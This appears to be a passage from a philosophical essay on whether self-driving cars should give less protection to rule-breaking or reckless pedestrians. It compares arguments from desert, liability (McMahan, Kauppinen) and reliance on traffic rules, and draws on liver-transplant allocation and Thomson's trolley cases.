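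The third premise does not follow from the second. A sinner may deserve a less happy life than a saint, yet it could be equally bad for either to end up ten units short of what they deserve. Kagan recognizes this possibility but rejects it because he finds it clear that the sinner's shortfall is less bad. That is a further intuition about whose losses matter more. Someone who doesn't share this intuition can believe in desert and still object almost equally to all four deaths.

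Arneson (2018), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, applies the principle "fault forfeits first" to situations where someone must die. If one person is significantly more culpable for the situation than the others, he thinks it morally preferable that this person die. But he assumes that the same number of people would die either way, and he denies that one should kill however many culpable people it takes to save one who is less culpable. The principle might therefore favor the person on the sidewalk over a single reckless pedestrian at equal risk, but it does not settle a choice between one person and three.

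### Who did wrong, and how much

The first premise is false of rule-breakers who cannot be blamed, such as the child running after a ball. For Arneson, culpable people are responsible agents who fail to meet a moral requirement and have no complete excuse. The requirement is to make a conscientious effort to work out what they owe to others and to act on it. By that standard, a person who checks carefully, sees an empty road and crosses on red may have done nothing wrong, but a car can hardly detect how conscientious someone was.

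Arneson's examples involve worse conduct than most jaywalking. In one, a spectator walks past signs warning of falling climbers and stands under a cliff, hoping to see someone fall. If a blameless climber falls towards him, the spectator may not save himself by killing the climber. Most people who cross on red, by contrast, are in a hurry and would be horrified to cause an accident.

Desert can even count against the person on the sidewalk. Arneson describes a woman driving on a mountain road who is about to be hit by an armored vehicle whose driver is blameless. A man standing on the shoulder wants her dead and is throwing snowballs at her car, without effect. If she can save herself only by destroying the armored vehicle or swerving into the man, Arneson thinks she must swerve. A system that followed desert in this way would differ from one that protected rule-followers, because it would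 sometimes protect a blameless person in the road at the expense of a malicious one on the sidewalk.

### Proportionality, luck and whole lives

Death is far more than a careless pedestrian deserves. Feinberg held that people most basically deserve attitudes, such as approval or disapproval, and that they deserve a form of treatment when it fittingly expresses that attitude. Honking might fittingly express disapproval of someone who stepped out without looking, but letting a car hit them would not.

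Defenders of "fault forfeits first" can answer that the principle doesn't treat death as a deserved penalty. It only ranks undeserved deaths, and nobody in the sidewalk case deserves to die. This is a good answer to the charge that the car would be executing people for jaywalking, but proportionality also limits how much less protection the jaywalkers should get. Jaywalking is a minor wrong, so it should reduce their protection only slightly, which is not enough to outweigh 0.9 of an expected death.

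Harming someone too much may also be a worse mistake than being too lenient. Hurka's review of *The Geometry of Desert* (2014) points out that, on Kagan's preferred view, it is less bad if a vicious person suffers more than they deserve than if they suffer too little. Hurka expects many people to think instead that punishing even a bad person too much is the greater injustice. Kagan's claim is about vicious people, so it doesn't support treating an ordinary careless pedestrian harshly.

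Luck raises another difficulty, because most people who cross carelessly reach the other side. If two people step out in the same way and only one meets a car that cannot stop, they have done the same wrong and seem to deserve the same treatment, but only one is likely to die. Defenders can reply that the reduced protection applies to both and luck determines whether it matters, and that the person on the sidewalk is unlucky too. This seems right but incomplete, because a tiny chance of a terrible penalty is not the same as a tiny penalty. If a city executed one jaywalker in a million, chosen by lot, hardly anyone would say that person deserved it. The car differs from the city because it has to endanger somebody. Defenders must therefore base their case on a comparison of the people in front of the car, and desert has to justify a large difference between them.

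It is also unclear why one minute's conduct should decide what someone deserves. The person crossing on red may be a kind nurse, and the one on the sidewalk may have just defrauded a pensioner. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Geometry of Desert*, Kagan takes no position on whether to judge people by particular acts or by their lives as a whole, though he does add up a person's virtue and vice. For Feldman, what people deserve depends partly on how much pleasure and pain they have already had, so a rule-breaker who has had a miserable life could deserve more than a fortunate rule-follower. If desert depends on whole lives, one crossing is almost no evidence of who deserves more, and a car would need information about the rest of each person's life.

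The best reply limits desert to the situation at hand. A student deserves a grade for the work done in one course, and Boris has lower priority than Amos because of the explosion, whatever he did the year before. Arneson's principle likewise concerns fault with respect to the situation that threatens people. This limit avoids any investigation of character, but it also means that the discount cannot come simply from how much happiness each person deserves overall, which Feldman's and Kagan's theories mainly measure. The size of the discount needs a separate justification, which Kagan's percentages don't provide.

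### Whether a car or its maker may act on desert

People often deserve something from someone in particular. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an elderly professor deserves respect from his unruly students. A careless pedestrian may deserve a rebuke from the driver who had to brake, or a fine from a court, but it doesn't follow that a car company may reduce that pedestrian's chance of survival. The company is also not well placed to judge fault, since its own product is part of the danger.

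Defenders can reply that someone holding the only dose of painkiller doesn't need a judge's authority to give it to Amos, because somebody must go without and the choice punishes nobody. A car in a forced choice is in a similar position. But in the painkiller example we know that Boris was negligent, while a car's software could only estimate who was at fault. The manufacturer also writes its rule in advance for thousands of strangers, so it has time to ask whether a public authority should make the decision, as Kriebitz and his colleagues think one should. Lack of standing is therefore a stronger objection to a company that chooses a discount privately than to a public rule, though even a public rule would have to work without reliable evidence of blame.

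### The liver transplant comparison

Transplant doctors have faced a similar question for decades, because heavy drinking can destroy the liver and there are too few donor livers. Suppose two patients need the same liver, and drinking caused the disease in only one of them. The argument from desert is that this patient should get lower priority for having caused the illness. The argument from prognosis is that both patients count equally, and that this patient should get lower priority only if the transplant would benefit them less, for example because a return to drinking would damage the new liver.

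The arguments from prognosis and desert can conflict. If the drinker would gain ten years of life and the other patient seven, the drinker comes first on prognosis. Discounting the drinker's gain by 20 percent for desert leaves eight years, so the drinker still comes first, but a 40 percent discount leaves six and reverses the order. If both patients would gain ten years, only desert gives a reason to put the drinker second.

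Guidance in the United States prioritizes medical benefit. *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy* (2021), a nonbinding white paper from the ethics committee of the national transplant network (OPTN), allows programs to consider harmful behavior that is continuing, untreated and likely to compromise the transplant. Past behavior that a patient has overcome should not by itself disqualify them. The committee adds that genes, poverty and early life influence this behavior, and that excluding patients because of factors they cannot control would worsen existing inequalities.

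Transplant programs have nevertheless often required six months without alcohol. The rule began as a way to give the liver time to recover, according to *Recent advances in alcoholic hepatitis*, and by the late 1990s most American programs and insurers required it. Other reasons for it came later. *Liver transplantation for alcoholic hepatitis* mentions the shortage of organs, fear of relapse, and fear that giving livers to people with a "self-inflicted disease" would seem unfair. *The dual role dilemma of liver transplantation health care professionals* describes another interpretation, that six months of abstinence proves a patient is responsible enough to receive a liver. Critics reply that some patients cannot stay abstinent without treatment, which they may be unable to get.

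The medical case for requiring six months of abstinence before a liver transplant has weakened. Survival after transplants for alcohol-related disease was poor in the 1980s but is now comparable to survival after other liver transplants, according to *Alcohol-Related Liver Disease*. Patients with severe alcoholic hepatitis who do not respond to steroids have about a 25 percent chance of living six months, so many would die before they could meet the requirement. *Liver Transplantation for Alcohol-Related Liver Disease in 2026* reports that in one study, 94 percent of the 147 patients who received early transplants were alive after one year and 84 percent after three. Doctors select such patients carefully, so these results don't show that every heavy drinker would do as well. A review of 22 studies found that the length of abstinence before a transplant was a poor predictor of drinking afterwards,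 although some other studies found otherwise.

These findings weaken the argument from prognosis but not the argument from desert, since someone who thinks drinkers deserve less will think so however long drinkers survive. Mega, Franchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alcohol-related liver disease and access to liver transplantation* that ideas about who deserves care still affect patients' access, mostly through referral and evaluation before the formal allocation rules apply. They also give reasons to doubt such judgments. Alcohol use disorder is about 50 percent heritable, and only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of heavy drinkers develop cirrhosis, partly because of genetic differences, so someone who needs a transplant may have drunk no more than someone who never will.

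A car can take a pedestrian's likely outcome into account, as a doctor does with a patient's prognosis. If a pedestrian who is watching the traffic is more likely to jump clear, the car can assign that person a lower probability of harm, whether or not they are crossing legally. This estimate belongs in any calculation of total expected harm and doesn't depend on what the pedestrian deserves. A designer who then gives the pedestrian's safety less weight because they crossed on red is counting past conduct against them beyond its effect on the outcome, which the transplant guidance tells doctors to avoid.

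The comparison is imperfect because drinking mainly damages the drinker's own liver. The drinker adds to the demand for organs, but the other patient would have been ill anyway. In the sidewalk case, the person on the sidewalk was safe until three others stepped into the road. Someone could fully accept the transplant guidance and still think this difference matters, but their reason would be that the three endangered someone else, not that they deserve less protection.

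## Liability: losing a claim to protection by creating the risk

People are liable to a harm if they have lost, through their own action, the right not to suffer it, so that the harm does not wrong them. McMahan (2005) distinguishes liability from desert in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*. If someone deserves death, there is a reason to kill them even when nobody has to die, but liability alone provides no such reason. If a car can stop in time, for example, a pedestrian's liability is no reason to hit them. Because liability matters only when harm must fall on somebody, it fits forced choices better than desert does.

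### The conscientious driver

McMahan's main example is a man who keeps his car in good repair and always drives carefully. One day, through freak circumstances, the car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up with him inside. McMahan thinks that the driver is liable even though he is blameless, and that she would not wrong him by killing him.

Two other accounts of liability seem wrong to McMahan. On Judith Jarvis Thomson's account, a person is liable if they will violate someone's right not to be killed unless they are stopped, even if they are not responsible for what is happening. This would make a man liable if a villain pushed him off a cliff towards someone below. On the other account, only culpable people are liable, so the driver is not liable at all. McMahan proposes that people are liable if they are morally responsible, through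 action that lacks objective justification, for a threat of unjust harm to others. A justification is objective if it holds given all the facts, including those that nobody knew. The driver acted reasonably on what he knew, but there was in fact no good reason to take out a car that was about to veer into someone.

Responsibility also requires that the person could have foreseen the danger. In an example from McMahan, a villain secretly rigs a man's phone so that pressing "send" will set off a bomb. The man acts voluntarily and is about to kill someone, but he is not liable because phone calls do not normally endanger anyone. Everyone who drives, by contrast, knows that driving endangers people.

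The pedestrian could also have prevented the encounter by staying at home, but her walk imposed no comparable risk on the driver. McMahan thinks this difference, though slight, is enough to settle who should die when the harm cannot be divided. If it could be divided, she might have to accept a minor injury rather than kill him. Liability comes in degrees, and a reckless driver would be liable to more harm than a careful one.

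Kauppinen takes the reason for this from the philosopher Jonathan Quong's idea of local fairness. If someone does something that could foreseeably hurt others, and that danger becomes real, it is fairer for that person to bear the harm than for an innocent party to. Quong does not think this makes the conscientious driver liable. Careful driving benefits almost everyone, including people who never drive, and he thinks it unreasonable to hold one driver liable because his car happened to fail. McMahan answers that society can permit an activity on the understanding that those who engage in it are responsible for its consequences, even when they have taken due care.

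Lawyers call this idea strict liability, and they dispute it too. In *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk*, Steel (2025) notes that almost everyone agrees people may have to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable precautions. But he thinks a recent attempt to justify strict liability by fairness needs refinement. The argument from fairness is therefore stronger against reckless people than against careful ones.

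### Reckless and Lost Runners

Nobody in the sidewalk case is defending themselves, so McMahan's account does not apply directly. Kauppinen extends it to accidents with two examples. In Reckless, Tom, Dick and Harry are racing home from a party. They jump over a wall without looking and land in front of Ricky's truck. She cannot brake in time and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer towards Sven, because the three men's recklessness forces Ricky to choose.

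In Lost Runners, Abe, Ben and Constantine are running the Stockholm marathon on a route they have every reason to believe is closed to traffic. Misleading signs send them the wrong way, and they jump over a barrier in front of Billy's car. Billy can hit all three or steer into Ned, who is also walking back from lunch. The runners caused the danger, just as Tom, Dick and Harry did, but they could not have known they would. Kauppinen thinks they keep their full rights, and that Billy should therefore steer towards Ned and endanger one person instead of three.

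He generalizes from these cases in three steps, beginning with what it takes to be at least minimally responsible for a risky situation. The person must have acted voluntarily, been in a position to know that their action would create a non-negligible risk of such a situation, and been able to do something else without unreasonably burdening themselves or others.

In an unavoidable accident, a person is liable to harm if and only if they are at least minimally responsible for creating a situation in which someone must suffer harm or a risk of it, and the risk can be shifted to them. Being liable means only that they have lost a right. A further principle requires anyone who can shift a risk from a non-liable person to a liable one to do so, ideally in a way that reflects the degree of liability, and forbids shifting it in the other direction. This requirement is presumptive. Kauppinen allows,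 for instance, that parents might not have to direct a danger at their own child.

| Person | Could foresee the risk? | Had a reasonable alternative? | Acted voluntarily? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner in Reckless | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lost Runner | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runner fleeing a terrorist attack | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person whom others push into the road | No | No | No | No |
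| Careful driver on a leisure trip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slightly |

If nobody is liable, the driver should minimize harm, but Kauppinen counts only claims that are strong enough compared with competing claims. For example, a driver who must either permanently injure a cyclist's arm or start a rockslide that destroys a thousand parked cars should start the rockslide, because no number of parked cars can outweigh that injury.

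The two running cases have the same layout, so a general reluctance to redirect danger cannot explain why they should end differently. But not everyone will agree that they should. McMahan wrote in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (1994) that there is a strong presumption against shifting harm from one person to another, even when doing so would reduce the total harm. A driver who accepted that presumption might stay on course in both cases, and then Sven's protection would not depend on the runners' recklessness.

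Kauppinen's Pushers case avoids this problem. Two people push a third into the path of a car because of a perceived insult, and the driver can swerve into the pushers instead. Kauppinen thinks the driver must swerve. For that to be right, the pushers' liability must outweigh both the reluctance to redirect danger and the larger number of deaths. Many people may agree, but the pushers attacked someone, and it is harder to believe that a driver must swerve into two people who merely crossed without looking.

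### The value of having had a choice

The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Kauppinen uses this idea to defend his account. Everyone has an objection to a principle that lets others direct a deadly risk at them, but the objection is weaker if they had a good opportunity to avoid the risk. In Scanlon's example, hazardous material is moved to a safer place, and people who had ample warning and a real chance to stay away may have no complaint if they are harmed. Sven has a stronger objection than Tom because Tom could have avoided endangering anybody by walking home, whereas Sven had already chosen to walk where walking is normally safe. Kauppinen adds that rule consequentialists, who judge moral rules by the results of people accepting them, could defend the same view by pointing to incentives.

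This defense depends on how good the opportunity to avoid the risk was. A warning protects people only if they can act on it, and a city that builds crosswalks half a mile apart has not given residents much of a choice. Scanlon asks whether others have done enough to put people in a position to choose well, and he rejects the view that people forfeit protection simply by choosing badly. Someone who crosses a highway to reach the only bus stop has a much stronger complaint than someone who sprints across it beside a footbridge, although both may have broken the same rule.

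### Three, 30 or 300 runners

Kauppinen does not say how many reckless runners would justify steering towards Sven. His comparison with self-defense suggests that the number hardly matters. If three robbers are trying to kill someone for her wallet, he thinks it is permissible to kill all three to save her, because they have forfeited their right not to be harmed and she has not. Thirty robbers would have forfeited that right too. But he allows that preventing a catastrophe could justify harming someone who is not liable, and 300 deaths might well count as a catastrophe. On this view, Ricky should spare Sven if there are three runners but perhaps endanger him if there are 300.

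Scanlon's theory supports a similar position. He compares individuals' objections one at a time, and considers how many people are on each side only when those objections are equally strong. This explains why Billy should save the three Lost Runners, whose objections are as strong as Ned's. In Reckless, each runner's objection is weaker than Sven's, and adding runners doesn't make any one objection stronger.

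The difficulty is that a runner is much less responsible than a robber. McMahan could let a slight difference in responsibility between driver and pedestrian decide the case because only one life was at stake on each side. In Reckless, the difference must also outweigh two additional lives. If a right can only be kept whole or lost entirely, a person loses protection through a moment's carelessness as completely as through attempted murder. If a right can be lost in part, as both philosophers accept, the runners keep some of their claim, and enough partial claims should eventually outweigh Sven's whole one.

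A responsibility discount expresses the second possibility. Suppose that everyone in front of the truck faces the same risk. With N runners and a discount r, the truck should stay in its lane as long as

N × (1 − r) ≤ 1.

A discount of 0.9 protects Sven against up to ten runners. Protecting him against 30 requires a discount of about 0.967, and against 300 about 0.997, so a designer who wants to protect him regardless of the number of runners has to treat their lives as worth almost nothing.

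Kauppinen's test for which claims count could avoid this if a reckless runner's claim were too weak to count against Sven's. Then 300 runners would no more outweigh Sven than three would, just as no number of cars outweighs the arm. Kauppinen does not apply the test this way, and doing so would be hard because the runners are about to lose their lives, which matter far more than parked cars. It seems more plausible that their claims are weaker but still count, and that liability therefore supports giving those claims less weight rather than imposing an absolute constraint.

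Large groups also make it less clear who created the danger. If Tom had stayed at the party, Dick and Harry would still have jumped in front of the truck, and Ricky would still have had to choose. The three were racing one another, so it is fair to hold them jointly responsible. But if 300 strangers left a stadium and each separately decided to cross against the signal, any one of them could truthfully say, "Sven would have been in the same danger without me."

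### People who endanger only themselves

Unlike the conscientious driver, Tom, Dick and Harry are not about to hit anyone. Kauppinen acknowledges that they themselves pose no significant risk to others, so liability to defensive harm does not cover them. He says they are liable instead because they made it necessary for someone to bear a risk. He thinks the argument from fairness applies even more naturally here than in self-defense, since that argument is about who should bear an unavoidable burden.

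But whether the runners endanger Sven depends on what the vehicle will do. People who run into the road endanger only themselves if vehicles never mount the footpath, but they endanger Sven too if vehicles minimize total harm. So a designer who says the runners have endangered Sven is describing the combined effect of their conduct and the designer's own policy.

That does not clear the runners, because people can be responsible for harm that comes about through someone else's decision. In McMahan's example, an official's legal arguments make it possible for interrogators to torture an innocent woman, and the official is liable even though someone else does the torturing. But a murderer's mother is not liable for his crimes merely because she chose to have a child. The runners seem closer to the official, because they leave Ricky no harmless option and anyone can foresee that a driver may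 swerve to avoid a person in the road.

A broader worry is that this reasoning applies well beyond traffic. A heavy drinker who needs a liver joins a waiting list on which someone must go without. If the drinker could have foreseen this and had a reasonable alternative, fairness seems to require that the drinker go without, which conflicts with American transplant guidance. Kauppinen limits his principle to unavoidable accidents, but the argument from fairness does not explain the limit. Someone who accepts the guidance could reply that the other patient was already ill, whereas Sven was safe, but this brings back the distinction between redirecting harm and letting it take its course.

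### Whether this is too harsh on careless people

Kauppinen's argument draws on luck egalitarianism, the view that people's shares of benefits and harms should reflect their choices rather than circumstances they did not choose. Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck, the outcome of a gamble that a person chose to take, from brute luck, which does not result from such a choice. Tom would suffer bad option luck if the truck hit him, while Sven would suffer bad brute luck if it hit him instead. One could object that walking on a footpath is also a gamble, since vehicles sometimes leave the road. Kauppinen replies that a meteor could also hit your house, and that the distinction is useful even if its boundary is unclear.

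Critics of luck egalitarianism think it treats imprudent people cruelly. Elizabeth Anderson, in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), describes an uninsured driver who causes a crash by making an illegal turn. Paramedics learn that he was at fault and leave him to die. Marc Fleurbaey imagines a reckless motorcyclist who rides without a helmet, injures only himself and cannot pay for the operation he needs. Both men took risks that turned out badly, but refusing to treat them seems monstrous.

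These examples are weaker evidence against Kauppinen than they appear, because operating on the motorcyclist harms nobody else. Suppose instead that he has hit a pedestrian, both will die without immediate surgery, and only one surgeon is available. Operating on the pedestrian first no longer seems cruel. Kauppinen's principle applies only to conflicts of this kind, so it does not justify a car braking late when a reckless person is alone in the road.

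The harshness objection does show that careless people still have strong claims to help. The motorcyclist is fully responsible for his injuries, and society still owes him an expensive operation. If he keeps his claim despite his recklessness, Tom, Dick and Harry keep theirs, and it is hard to see why their three claims should count for nothing against Sven's. This is another reason to doubt that liability could justify a discount close to 1.

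Luck egalitarians also have reason to object when luck determines which careless people are harmed. Thousands of people run across roads without looking, and almost all of them get home. *Accident Law for Egalitarians* defends a strong form of egalitarian fairness, under which justice should minimize the effects of random luck in core areas of social life, including liability for carelessness. By that standard, it is unfair that Tom should die while equally careless people are unharmed. An insurance fund can spread the financial cost of accidents over everyone who takes the same risk, but it cannot spread a death. Fairness between Tom and Sven may favor Sven, but fairness between Tom and other careless people is no longer achievable once the truck is about to hit someone.

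### Why passengers may be liable

On Kauppinen's account, people can be liable even if they have broken no rule. Sherry is driving carefully to lunch when her car goes out of control and heads for Peter, who is sunbathing in a park. She can let it hit him or steer into a ravine and risk her own life. She is slightly liable, because driving near unprotected people is foreseeably dangerous and she didn't need to go out for lunch. Peter is not liable, because the chance that sunbathing in a park would force a choice between two lives was negligible. Kauppinen still leaves open whether Sherry must sacrifice herself, because morality may permit people to give their own lives some priority. A bystander who could steer the car by remote control should send it into the ravine, because the bystander's own life is not at stake.

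The programmer of a self-driving car is in the bystander's position. Jerry's self-driving car goes out of control in the same way and can hit Janey, another sunbather, or go into the ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry chose to use a machine that he knew could endanger others, so he is slightly liable, and the programmer owes him no special loyalty. By default, then, the car should put more of the risk on Jerry. Kauppinen would not let owners change this setting to save themselves. He thinks it isn't too demanding to ask them to accept a tiny chance of dying in a rare accident, even if it would be too demanding to ask Sherry to drive into the ravine.

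Kauppinen suggests that Jerry and Janey should share the burden because Jerry's liability is low. The car could choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of risking Jerry's life and a 1/5 chance of risking Janey's. If the person chosen were certain to die and this happened a thousand times, about 800 passengers and 200 outsiders would die. With equal risks, any responsibility discount above zero would instead send every car into the ravine, killing 1,000 passengers and no outsiders. The lottery resembles McMahan's suggestion that the pedestrian should share the cost with the conscientious driver, except that it divides the chance of harm instead of the harm itself.

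The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin deny that someone like Jerry is responsible. They argue that he did only what other users of self-driving cars do and was unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck can free a person from blame without freeing them from liability. He also compares users to supervisors, who share responsibility for what their subordinates do. The comparison is weak for a taxi passenger, who can choose a destination but can't inspect the brakes or change the software. The company that runs the fleet is more like a supervisor, but it is not in the car, so nobody can shift a risk of death onto it.

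Passengers also differ in whether they had a reasonable alternative. Someone on the way to hospital may have had none, and a small child did not choose the trip. McMahan considers reasons for driving that range from answering an emergency call to taking a sick dog to the vet or giving a philosophy paper, and finds no principled point at which the driver becomes liable. A car's navigation data might show that its destination is a hospital, but not whether the passenger is a patient or is visiting the cafeteria.

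Replying to Kauppinen in *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard agrees that responsibility for risk matters but suspects that it also matters who would count as killing whom. If an ordinary car fatally hits a bystander, its driver has killed someone, which may be part of why the driver should bear the danger. Responsibility for the risk may also matter indirectly, by helping to explain why people would see the user of a driverless car as doing the harm the car does. If Woollard is right, passengers may have less claim to protection than reckless pedestrians do, because Jerry might count as killing Janey, but if Ricky steered into Sven, nobody would say that Tom had killed Sven.

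Another of Woollard's examples shows that liability cannot be the only reason for protecting people outside the car. It adapts a case by Frances Kamm, who was already writing about a preprogrammed ambulance in 1996 (Nyholm 2023, *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*). A driverless car is taking a passenger to hospital along a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. The passenger will die from the delay if the car stops, but the car will crush the pedestrian if it continues. The car should clearly stop, yet the passenger had no reasonable alternative to the trip and so isn't liable under Kauppinen's conditions. Woollard explains this by a constraint against doing harm, which is stricter than any duty to prevent harm. Such a constraint would also protect the person on the sidewalk, whether or not the people in the road were reckless.

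In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, which summarizes the argument, Woollard adds that the exact form of this constraint is unsettled for machines. A car is not a human agent, and people have not yet agreed whose actions its movements are. What society may demand of passengers also depends partly on convention. Regulators could require empty cars to put themselves in the way of a crash to save lives, as a condition of using the roads. If someone were inside, the shield would still be the car rather than the passenger's body, but the maneuver would endanger the passenger, and Woollard thinks people have some protection against that.

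### Mixed traffic

Liability becomes harder to assign when everyone involved chose to travel. McMahan considers a conscientious driver whose car threatens another driver instead of a pedestrian. Both drivers have imposed the same risk on other people, but he thinks only the one whose car goes out of control is liable. On his view, liability requires causing a threat as well as taking a risk, and which driver causes the threat can be a matter of luck.

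Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* analyzes these conflicts without sorting people by responsibility. In one case, a bus with a human driver and 30 passengers swerves around an animal on a cliffside road and into the lane of a self-driving car. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90 percent chance of going over the cliff and killing all 31 people, or about 28 expected deaths. If the car turns into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10 percent risk of dying. Berkey argues that fairness forbids manufacturers to program cars to systematically put their own occupants first.

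Berkey's main concern is that self-driving cars will probably be expensive at first, so a policy of protecting their occupants would shift risk from richer people to poorer people who still drive themselves. He thinks it would be wrong for any company to be the first to sell cars with such a policy, but that if one does, it is probably permissible for its competitors to follow. That exception is harder to justify on Kauppinen's account. If people outside the car have a right not to bear a passenger's risk, they still have it after another company has violated it.

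A liability discount could even make the inequality worse. If self-driving cars become safer for others, people who still drive themselves will have chosen the more dangerous way to travel, which seems like a reason to hold them more responsible when something goes wrong. The condition about reasonable alternatives would excuse drivers who cannot afford a self-driving car, but a car cannot detect whether another driver is poor or just likes driving.

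### Telling recklessness from honest mistakes

The cases Reckless Runners and Lost Runners look almost the same from the road, since in each, three people jump over a barrier in front of a vehicle. Kauppinen thinks humans are fairly good at telling such cases apart, since people resent a passenger who shoves them through inattention but not one who loses balance. He thought near-future vehicles would be unable to do this in real time and so could not shift risk as his principle requires. He made that assessment when prototypes still sometimes misread traffic lights, and better perception could weaken it.

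However, better perception would not supply facts that are not visible in the scene. Ricky recognizes recklessness from the men's appearance and the time of year, and Billy recognizes the marathon from the runners' clothes and what he knows about the race. A car could look up a marathon's route, but judging that young men are drunk because they look like fraternity members would mean relying on the kind of personal features that German rules exclude.

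The effect of uncertainty is easy to calculate if liability works as a discount. In the original sidewalk case, suppose the car estimates a probability p that the three people in the road are responsible for the danger. Their average weight is then 1 − rp, and the choice flips when

1.5 × (1 − rp) = 0.6,

or rp = 0.6. With a discount of 0.8, the car must be at least 75 percent sure that they are responsible before it stays in its lane. If it is less than 60 percent sure, even a discount of 1 is not enough. A car that cannot distinguish recklessness from honest mistakes will therefore often do what it would have done without any discount. Designers can avoid judging states of mind by using a proxy for responsibility, as Maximilian Geisslinger and his colleagues do in their trajectory planner, but any proxy will misclassify some people like the Lost Runners.

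Kauppinen concludes that there is some moral reason to restrict self-driving cars, though he does not call for a ban. The cars might save many lives and still violate the rights of people who are not liable, which he thinks public discussion has ignored. If such cases are rare enough and the benefits large enough, the violations may be acceptable. Alternatively, the law could require humans to take over where collisions with people are likely. He accepts that this would probably cause more accidents in total. The advantage of human control depends on drivers being able to judge recklessness and act on that judgment in the second before a crash. Kauppinen's evidence is about resentment and honking, and people have more time for those reactions than for decisions just before a crash.

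Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that if self-driving cars become as available, affordable and useful as ordinary cars, and endanger others less, driving oneself will be wrong for the same reason that drunk driving is wrong now. In their view, people must not use a means significantly more dangerous to others when an equally good one is available. They would also support a ban on selling new cars that people drive themselves.

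The two positions conflict only if self-driving cars reduce deaths overall but increase deaths among people who are not liable. Suppose human drivers in a city would kill 100 people a year, 60 of them not liable, and self-driving cars would kill 70, 65 of them not liable. Total deaths would fall by 30, but deaths among people who had no part in creating the danger would rise by five. This is possible, but only if the cars' mistakes about liability killed more non-liable people than their better driving saved. Forced choices are rare in traffic, and ordinary crashes also kill non-liable people, such as pedestrians on sidewalks. Cars that crash much less often would therefore probably protect non-liable people better too, even if they could never tell who was liable.

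## Reliance: the expectations that rules create

A car that cannot tell whether the people in front of it were reckless can still tell that someone is on a sidewalk. An argument from reliance needs little more information than that. Reliance means planning one's conduct on the expectation that others will keep to the rules, and the argument starts from what the rules led the rule-follower to expect:

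1. Traffic rules mark some places and acts, such as walking on a sidewalk or crossing on green, as safe from vehicles.
2. People give up other options in order to comply, for example by waiting at a red signal.
3. Their expectation of safety is therefore legitimate.
4. Defeating that expectation wrongs them in a way that harming a rule-breaker does not.

This argument doesn't depend on the rule-breakers' character. The three people in the road may be kinder than the person on the sidewalk, and they may have stepped out through an honest mistake. The premises also don't establish how serious the wrong is, and in the sidewalk case it has to be serious enough to justify 0.9 additional expected deaths.

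### Legitimate expectations and fair play

The best-known source for the third premise is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which separates legitimate expectations from moral worth. Rawls argues that people, however virtuous or wicked, acquire claims when they do what just institutions encourage, and that those institutions must honor these claims. In his view, public rules similarly let people rely on one another and object when others fail to meet their expectations.

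Rawls requires the rules to be just, and the car lobby's promotion of jaywalking ordinances casts doubt on whether traffic law meets that requirement. But the complaints about those ordinances concern the limits on where people may walk. Someone who thinks those limits are unjust can still accept the rule that keeps vehicles off sidewalks, which is the rule a person on the sidewalk relies on.

Under the principle of fair play, a carmaker has duties to pedestrians even if it never promised them a safe sidewalk. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955) that people who restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Rawls later developed this into a duty of fair play. Pedestrians who wait at red signals let traffic move faster, which benefits a company that runs cars on those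 streets. The company owes them restraint in return, which includes keeping its cars off the sidewalk.

Robert Nozick objected that people cannot put others under an obligation just by giving them benefits they never requested. If your neighbors take turns entertaining the street over a public address system, you don't owe them a day of your time just because you sometimes listened. This objection is a weak defense for a company that chose to put cars on the road, but a better one for a pedestrian who never asked for the signals and would have preferred a street without cars.

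Fair play is also a weak reason to give the three people in the road less protection. They took advantage of other people's patience by crossing on red, but they gained perhaps half a minute, and a small fine would make up for that. The person on the sidewalk may well have done the same thing that morning.

### The picnic on the disused track

Judith Jarvis Thomson's "Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem" (1976) contains a case in which an assurance seems to outweigh the number of lives at stake. In the basic trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think turning it is permissible. *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022), a lecture handout, summarizes a variant in which the five are track workmen who were warned about the dangers of their job and paid extra to accept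 them. The one on the side track is having lunch at a picnic spot that the Mayor set up and guaranteed to be safe from trolleys, and would not have considered eating there without that guarantee. Thomson suggests that the picnicker has a stronger claim against the trolley than the workmen do, which may make it permissible for the driver to stay on course and kill the five.

Nobody in this story has broken a rule or created the danger, so neither desert nor liability can explain the picnicker's stronger claim. A general reluctance to redirect danger cannot explain it either, since Thomson accepts turning the trolley in the basic case. But the variant adds a warning on one track and a guarantee on the other, and either could explain the difference.

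Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, returned to the case without mentioning the warnings or the pay. The side track has been out of use for ten years. The Mayor has invited convalescents from the City Hospital to eat there and guaranteed that no trolley will ever be turned onto it for any reason. While out for a walk, the Mayor happens to be standing by the switch. Thomson thinks he clearly may not turn the trolley, because the convalescent has a right against him "generated by an official promise" and has relied on that promise. To her great surprise, some people disagreed, and she concluded that they considered the right less stringent than she did.

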